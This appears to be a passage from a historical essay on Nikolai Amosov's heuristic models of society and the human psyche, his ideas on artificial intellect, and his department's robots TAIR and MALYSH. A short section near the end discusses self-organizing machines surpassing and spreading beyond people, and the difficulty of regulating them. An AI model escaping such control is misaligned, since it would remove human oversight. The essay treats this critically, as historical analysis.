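Amosov raises a serious objection to his own scheme. People invent things, and inventions change society and what its members want. He concludes that nobody can know a society's programs exactly, that long-range forecasts will always be unreliable, and that planners cannot set an economy's course many years ahead. He mentions control of the emotions and an artificial intellect with human creative energy as examples of discoveries a model could not predict.

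Amosov answers that discoveries this important are fairly rare, and that modelers can keep control close to the optimum by correcting their models in time. This is reasonable for an economic plan, which officials can revise every year, but less so for the choice of a social system. Two of his three criteria, stability and the capacity for progress, concern the distant future, so they depend on the forecasts he considers unreliable. Rebuilding a country is also much harder to reverse than changing the temperature of a patient's blood.

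Economists made a related objection to Jay Forrester, whose method Ivakhnenko grouped with Amosov's. Forrester's *system dynamics* represents a system as quantities that accumulate, such as population or capital, and flows that raise or lower them through feedback. In *World Dynamics* (1971), he modeled population, capital, the share of capital in agriculture, natural resources and pollution, and many runs of the model ended in decline. Gál (1978), in *Kybernetické modelovanie sociálnych systémov* ("Cybernetic Modeling of Social Systems"), introduced Czechoslovak sociologists to the possibilities and limits of the cybernetic approach and described the topic as still unusual in their journals.

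The economist William Nordhaus subtitled his 1973 review of Forrester's book "Measurement without Data". He objected that Forrester had not drawn the model's relations from empirical studies. He also showed that different assumptions about population, technical progress or the replacement of scarce resources could radically change the forecast. Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had misunderstood the model and misused the data.

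Nordhaus's objection also applies to Amosov's proposal, since specialists would use their judgment to assign values to the characteristics of whole social groups. Amosov was more open about the problem, because he called these values provisional and wanted experiments to replace them. His models are therefore acceptable as hypotheses, but a government would have little reason to reorganize a country based on them. The sensitivity to technical progress is especially damaging, because he says nobody can predict that progress.

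### The 1971 paper and his later views

Amosov returned to the subject in 1971 in the Kyiv journal *Kibernetika*. The US government's Joint Publications Research Service, which had also translated the booklet as *Modeling of complex systems, USSR*, issued the article in English that June as a seven-page report, *Heuristic models of social systems, USSR*. Another English version followed in the journal *Cybernetics*. That version, *Heuristic models of social systems* (Amosov, 1973), describes quantitative computer models of systems from the cell to society as "becoming very common in science". Amosov says that they can predict how a system will behave under different conditions, improve its control and suggest new experiments. In 1968, he had written that a detailed working model of society was not yet possible.

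This work never became as well known as his surgery. The sociologist Volodymyr Paniotto notes in *Амосов и моделирование социальных процессов* ("Amosov and the Modeling of Social Processes", 2014) that few people know of it, although Amosov came second in a television vote for the greatest Ukrainian. But Paniotto says Amosov played a role in developing social modeling in Ukraine.

In the preface to his *Encyclopedia*, which lists sociology and politics among his fields, Amosov wrote in old age that he was more of a dilettante outside surgery and that the book could not claim enough scientific depth. He left his earlier text in place and added notes, because he thought it dishonest to delete outdated ideas. His department had broken up in the 1990s, and only the group working on artificial intellect remained.

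Amosov writes that he also revised his politics after Gorbachev's reforms. In Soviet times, he had thought his society fairer than the West because he valued guaranteed work, pensions, medical care and cheap housing more than a free press. He writes that he learned only much later how Western workers really lived. If he had assigned the values for a comparison of the two systems in 1968, the model would have included his mistaken picture of Western life as well as his preferences.

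## How did he model the psyche, and how did that lead to artificial reason?

Amosov wanted to build models of society out of typical people, so he needed an account of how a person chooses what to do. He started with a simple animal brain and added parts to it. An animal without a cerebral cortex has only inborn models of the outside world, and experience can only make some of them easier to excite. A cortex can form new models because the links between its cells strengthen with use and weaken without it.

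A single scene excites models of the whole, its parts and its qualities at the same time. The more models a brain holds, the more of them compete, but the animal has to act on one.

### How one model comes to dominate

Amosov supposes that the brain has an *amplification and inhibition system*, which he calls the SUT after its Russian initials. It consists of a central station with branches spread through the cortex. At each moment it strengthens the model that is already the most excited, either because the outside stimulus is strong or because the animal's feelings support that model, and suppresses the others. Feelings also supply the SUT with what he calls "nervous energy".

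Amosov calls this selection *attention* and treats it as the first step of consciousness. Attention moves from one thing to the next. In his example, an animal recognizes a wolf, a sheep and a river in turn, and temporary links between the three models hold the whole situation in memory. The animal then forms its response by adding up its reactions to the separate elements.

Amosov introduces the SUT as a supposition and gives no physiological evidence for it. He argues that purposeful behavior would be impossible if many models acted at once. That is a good reason to expect some kind of selection, but it does not show that the brain has a central station. In his own account of simpler animals, strong models suppress weak ones without an SUT. He says only that a larger number of models requires more order.

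### The subconscious and the imagination

People have far more cortical models than animals, so Amosov expects them to have a stronger SUT. The models it strengthens carry on the current activity. The suppressed models keep gathering information about secondary events inside and outside the body, and one of them can take over when its information becomes more important. For example, a person absorbed in conversation may notice hunger only when it becomes strong. Amosov calls this background work the *subconscious*, and he stresses that it is a way of processing information rather than a region of the brain.

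Amosov describes consciousness as another program. Besides attention, it includes the ability to tell real things from imagined ones and the present from memories and expectations, as well as separate models of "I" and "not-I", meaning other people. Humans also learned to disconnect from real stimuli and try things out on their models first, which is how Amosov defines imagination.

Speech adds a second set of models alongside the images. At first a word only stands for an image, but later words can create images of things the person has never experienced. These images can influence behavior as strongly as anything the person has seen, or more strongly. Amosov explains religious faith this way, using hell as his example.

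Creativity combines existing models into new ones, through a deliberate search or by chance. In his *Encyclopedia*, Amosov later argued that concentrating too hard on one model harms this process. He thought excitation should wander around the cortex so that the subconscious occasionally produces a good idea. For this reason, he rejected meditation and repeated prayer for himself.

### A tired doctor makes a choice

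Amosov describes a decision as a series of imagined trials. An outside event first triggers several feelings. Some come from instincts and others, such as duty, from upbringing, and they may push the person toward different actions. The person imagines each action, estimates how pleasant and unpleasant it would feel, and remembers the result.

The person then considers the actions from the viewpoint of other people, usually those close to the person. The feelings the person expects them to have produce pleasant or unpleasant feelings in the person. Finally, the person compares all the variants and picks the one that most excites the brain's center of the pleasant and least excites its center of the unpleasant. The action begins only after this choice, and the same channels correct it along the way.

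The following example and its scores are invented. A hungry doctor is about to leave work when a nurse asks for help with a patient. Hunger is a reason to go home, and the patient's interest is a reason to do an examination now. The doctor's spouse is waiting and would prefer that a colleague take over. Each cell gives the pleasant and unpleasant feelings the doctor expects.

| Action | From own needs and duty | From the patient's reaction | From the spouse's reaction | Total pleasant | Total unpleasant | Difference |
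|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go home | 6 and 2 | 0 and 5 | 2 and 0 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Examine the patient | 3 and 3 | 6 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Ask a colleague | 4 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Going home would win with a difference of 4 if the doctor considered only the first column, but it comes last once the other people count. Amosov's rule does not settle the choice between the remaining two actions, because examining the patient brings the most pleasant feeling and asking a colleague brings the least unpleasant. A modeler has to decide how to weigh pleasant feelings against unpleasant ones. Subtracting the totals favors the examination, but if unpleasant feelings count double, asking a colleague wins by 2 to 1.

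Amosov says the choice also depends on how strongly circumstances have aroused the instincts and how firmly upbringing has trained the social programs. If the doctor has not eaten all day, the pleasure of going home might rise from 6 to 11. The difference for going home would then be 6, and the doctor would leave.

The scheme can explain self-sacrifice, because upbringing can make duty very pleasant or shame very unpleasant. But it can also explain any other choice if the modeler assigns the scores after seeing what the person did. To test it, a modeler would have to fix the scores using some decisions and then use them to predict others.

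The scores are also difficult to obtain. Amosov allows that much of the comparison happens in the subconscious, so people may be unable to report it. In his *Encyclopedia*, he recalls modeling his own "I" as a cycle of stimuli, feelings, actions and "payment" from the environment. He writes that the models did not help him live and that his decisions came from the subconscious almost spontaneously.

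His department nevertheless tried to predict behavior. In *Heuristic Personality Models*, which Amosov co-wrote, Ol'shanikov, Belov and colleagues (1973) described two models of personality in the form of computer programs. They wanted a method for predicting how a person would probably behave in certain situations, which they thought would be useful in psychotherapy, social psychology and sociology. Amosov's proposed model of society needed the same kind of prediction for each social group.

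### Intellect without a personality

In 1968 Amosov had set a narrower goal for artificial intellect. He defined it as a heuristic model of the brain's "semantic" program for processing information, as distinct from its "emotional" program. It would not yet model a personality in the full sense, because it would lack programs of creativity and will.

Amosov wanted an artificial intellect because most scientific knowledge was in words, and nobody knew how to turn words into working models. It would build a structural picture from a verbal description, as he believed the cortex does. He thought this was possible but difficult, mainly because of abstract concepts. The machine could then do a considerable share of the work of processing scientific literature, which was growing every year "like an avalanche".

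Separating meaning from emotion fits poorly with his theory of the psyche, in which feelings power the SUT and help decide which model gets attention. He also says needs and interests, which people experience as feelings, drive the search for knowledge. A purely semantic machine would need some other way to decide what matters in a text. If it only processed literature, a user could guide it by asking a question, but a machine that had to find its own problems would need something more like feelings.

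Amosov seems to have recognized that a semantic machine differs from an artificial intellect with human creative energy. He presents the machine as a next step for research, but he lists such an intellect among the discoveries that nobody can foresee.

### Machines that exceed people

Amosov calls a joint model "smarter" than its makers because of the effects it can reveal. He also uses the word for any system that contains more models and more high semantic levels. A machine could be smarter in either sense without having goals of its own.

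However, he expected computers to become more independent. In 1968 they controlled things according to people's will. In the future, he writes, they will have their own direct links with nature, technology, people and even books. With further improvement, they might have an almost unlimited ability to create complex models, including ones that learn and organize themselves.

The fourth class in Amosov's table of systems, after the cell, the organism and society, takes this furthest. It consists of machines with an unlimited flexible structure, and its new quality is "unlimited self-organization and spread". He adds that this class may never arise. He does not explain why it would surpass society, but he says elsewhere that people, as biological systems, have little hope of changing quickly. Artificial elements would not have that limitation. He does not discuss what would happen to people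 if such machines spread.

Amosov comes closest to addressing control when he remarks that people can regulate the learning by which a machine alters its own programs. He gives no method for doing this, and he does not say who would set the limits or how anyone would notice that a program had changed in a harmful way.

Amosov usually corrects a model by comparing it with the original system. That could work for a model of the heart, because doctors can measure a real heart. It would not work for a machine that had surpassed people, because there would be no original to compare it with. He also argues that a controller simpler than its object cannot form a very exact model of it, and this limit would apply to people trying to regulate a machine more complex than themselves.

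He became more confident over the next few years. In *Modeling of intelligence*, Amosov (1974) expected that researchers would soon be able to develop models "isomorphic to the algorithmic structure of human intelligence", matching it part for part and link for link. He believed that these models would eventually surpass human intelligence and that an artificial intelligence could greatly speed up science. A matching structure alone would only make the models equal to human intelligence, so the advantage would have to come from something else, such as speed, memory or size.

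### Books, automata and a robot in the park

Amosov published *Искусственный разум* ("Artificial Mind") in 1969, the year after the booklet. In 1973, he and A. M. Kasatkin, L. M. Kasatkina and S. A. Talaev published *Автоматы и разумное поведение* ("Automata and Intelligent Behavior"), whose subtitle describes it as an experience in simulation.

The same four researchers and two others described related work in English in *Intelligent Behaviour Systems Based on Semantic Networks* (Amosov, Kasatkin and colleagues, 1973). They set out a hypothesis about the main psychological programs and how they interact, and represented these programs as *semantic networks*, in which nodes stand for concepts and links for the relations between them. They reported some experiments, and their models covered planning, decision making, forming complex concepts and evaluating situations. This was broader than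 the intellect Amosov had defined in 1968, because in his scheme of the psyche feelings do the evaluating.

Meanwhile, one of the co-authors, E. M. Kussul, was leading the department into robotics. According to the department's history, which a website on early robots reproduces as *1972-5 – TAIR Autonomous Robot*, Amosov "strongly objected" to this digression into hardware until his colleagues reassured him. The history does not give his reasons, but he had already listed the drawbacks of physical models in the booklet.

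The department built TAIR, the Transport Automatic Integral Robot, between 1972 and 1975. According to the department's history, it was the first autonomous transport robot in the USSR. It was a three-wheeled power barrow with a rangefinder and touch sensors, controlled by a neural network built as an electronic circuit. The network's nodes were transistor circuits, and its links were resistors. All the elements of such a circuit can act at once, which is useful for a moving vehicle.

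The researchers tested TAIR in the park beside Amosov's heart clinic. They gave it the coordinates of a destination, which it had to reach while avoiding people, trees and benches. The tests showed that a hardware network could in principle control a fully autonomous robot. They also showed that getting a robot to interact with natural surroundings was complicated, and that the network needed to be trainable.

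Amosov had anticipated the second problem in the booklet, where he wrote that learning is even harder to reproduce in an analog machine than the behavior of the elements, and that forming new links is extremely hard. An ordinary resistor keeps the same value however often current passes through it, so a link made from one does not strengthen with use, unlike the links in his model of the cortex.

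The team presented TAIR, with a short film, at an international conference on artificial intelligence in Tbilisi in 1975. *Transport Robot with Network Control System* (Amosov, Kussul and Fomenko, 1975) described the network's inputs and general structure and a program for refining it. In the paper printed just before it, *Active Semantic Networks in Robots with Independant Control* (1975), Amosov, Kasatkin and Kasatkina applied the semantic networks to robots as well.

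In 1979 the department built a prototype called MALYSH to study robots that could be taught. The Soviet Ministry of Defense ordered a later robot, MAVR, which crossed rough ground on barrel-shaped wheels that held its control circuits. According to the department's history, Soviet industry could not make effective use of such machines, and interest in them faded.

Amosov himself continued to work on the theory. In 1979 he published a book, *Алгоритмы разума* ("Algorithms of the Mind"), and a paper in the journal *Kibernetika*, translated into English as *Algorithm of intellect and its evolution* (1979). When he wrote his *Encyclopedia* in old age, he still listed artificial intelligence among the subjects he intended to think about.

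### How much came from the booklet?

Most of the booklet's account of the psyche was probably not new. Amosov recalls filling notebooks with ideas about the mechanisms of thought before the war, as a young surgeon in Cherepovets. He had also published his hypothesis about the brain by 1965, in the monograph. The department's history lists the booklet among several works that developed the monograph's ideas.

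The booklet's own contribution was to place the brain in a series of complex systems and propose one method for modeling them all. It also defined artificial intellect as a product of that method. The personality programs of 1973 fit this plan well, and their authors called them heuristic models.

There is little evidence that the booklet directly shaped the later research. Amosov's 1979 paper cites the 1965 monograph, the books of 1969 and 1973, and a 1968 journal article on simulating thought, but not the booklet. Scientists seldom cite their popular works in journals, so the omission does not rule out an influence, but it suggests that he regarded the other works as the technical basis. The booklet had even less influence on the robots, since Kussul started that work over Amosov's objections.

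VESTA, a program the department developed in the 1980s, came closest to the method of heuristic modeling. It helped experts put their own knowledge, often vague and hard to formalize, into the structure of a neural network. The network could then turn itself into a decision support system. In 1968, Amosov had similarly asked specialists to put their knowledge into models.

Engineers design the general structure of the networks in today's leading AI systems, but training on large amounts of data sets the strength of the links, a job that Amosov gave to specialists. This is closer to Ivakhnenko's idea of using data to select the model. In 1974 Amosov predicted that artificial intelligence would speed up science, and he expected it to come from modeling intelligence and from physiologists' research on the brain. His prediction about science could still hold, even though today's AI was built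 in another way.
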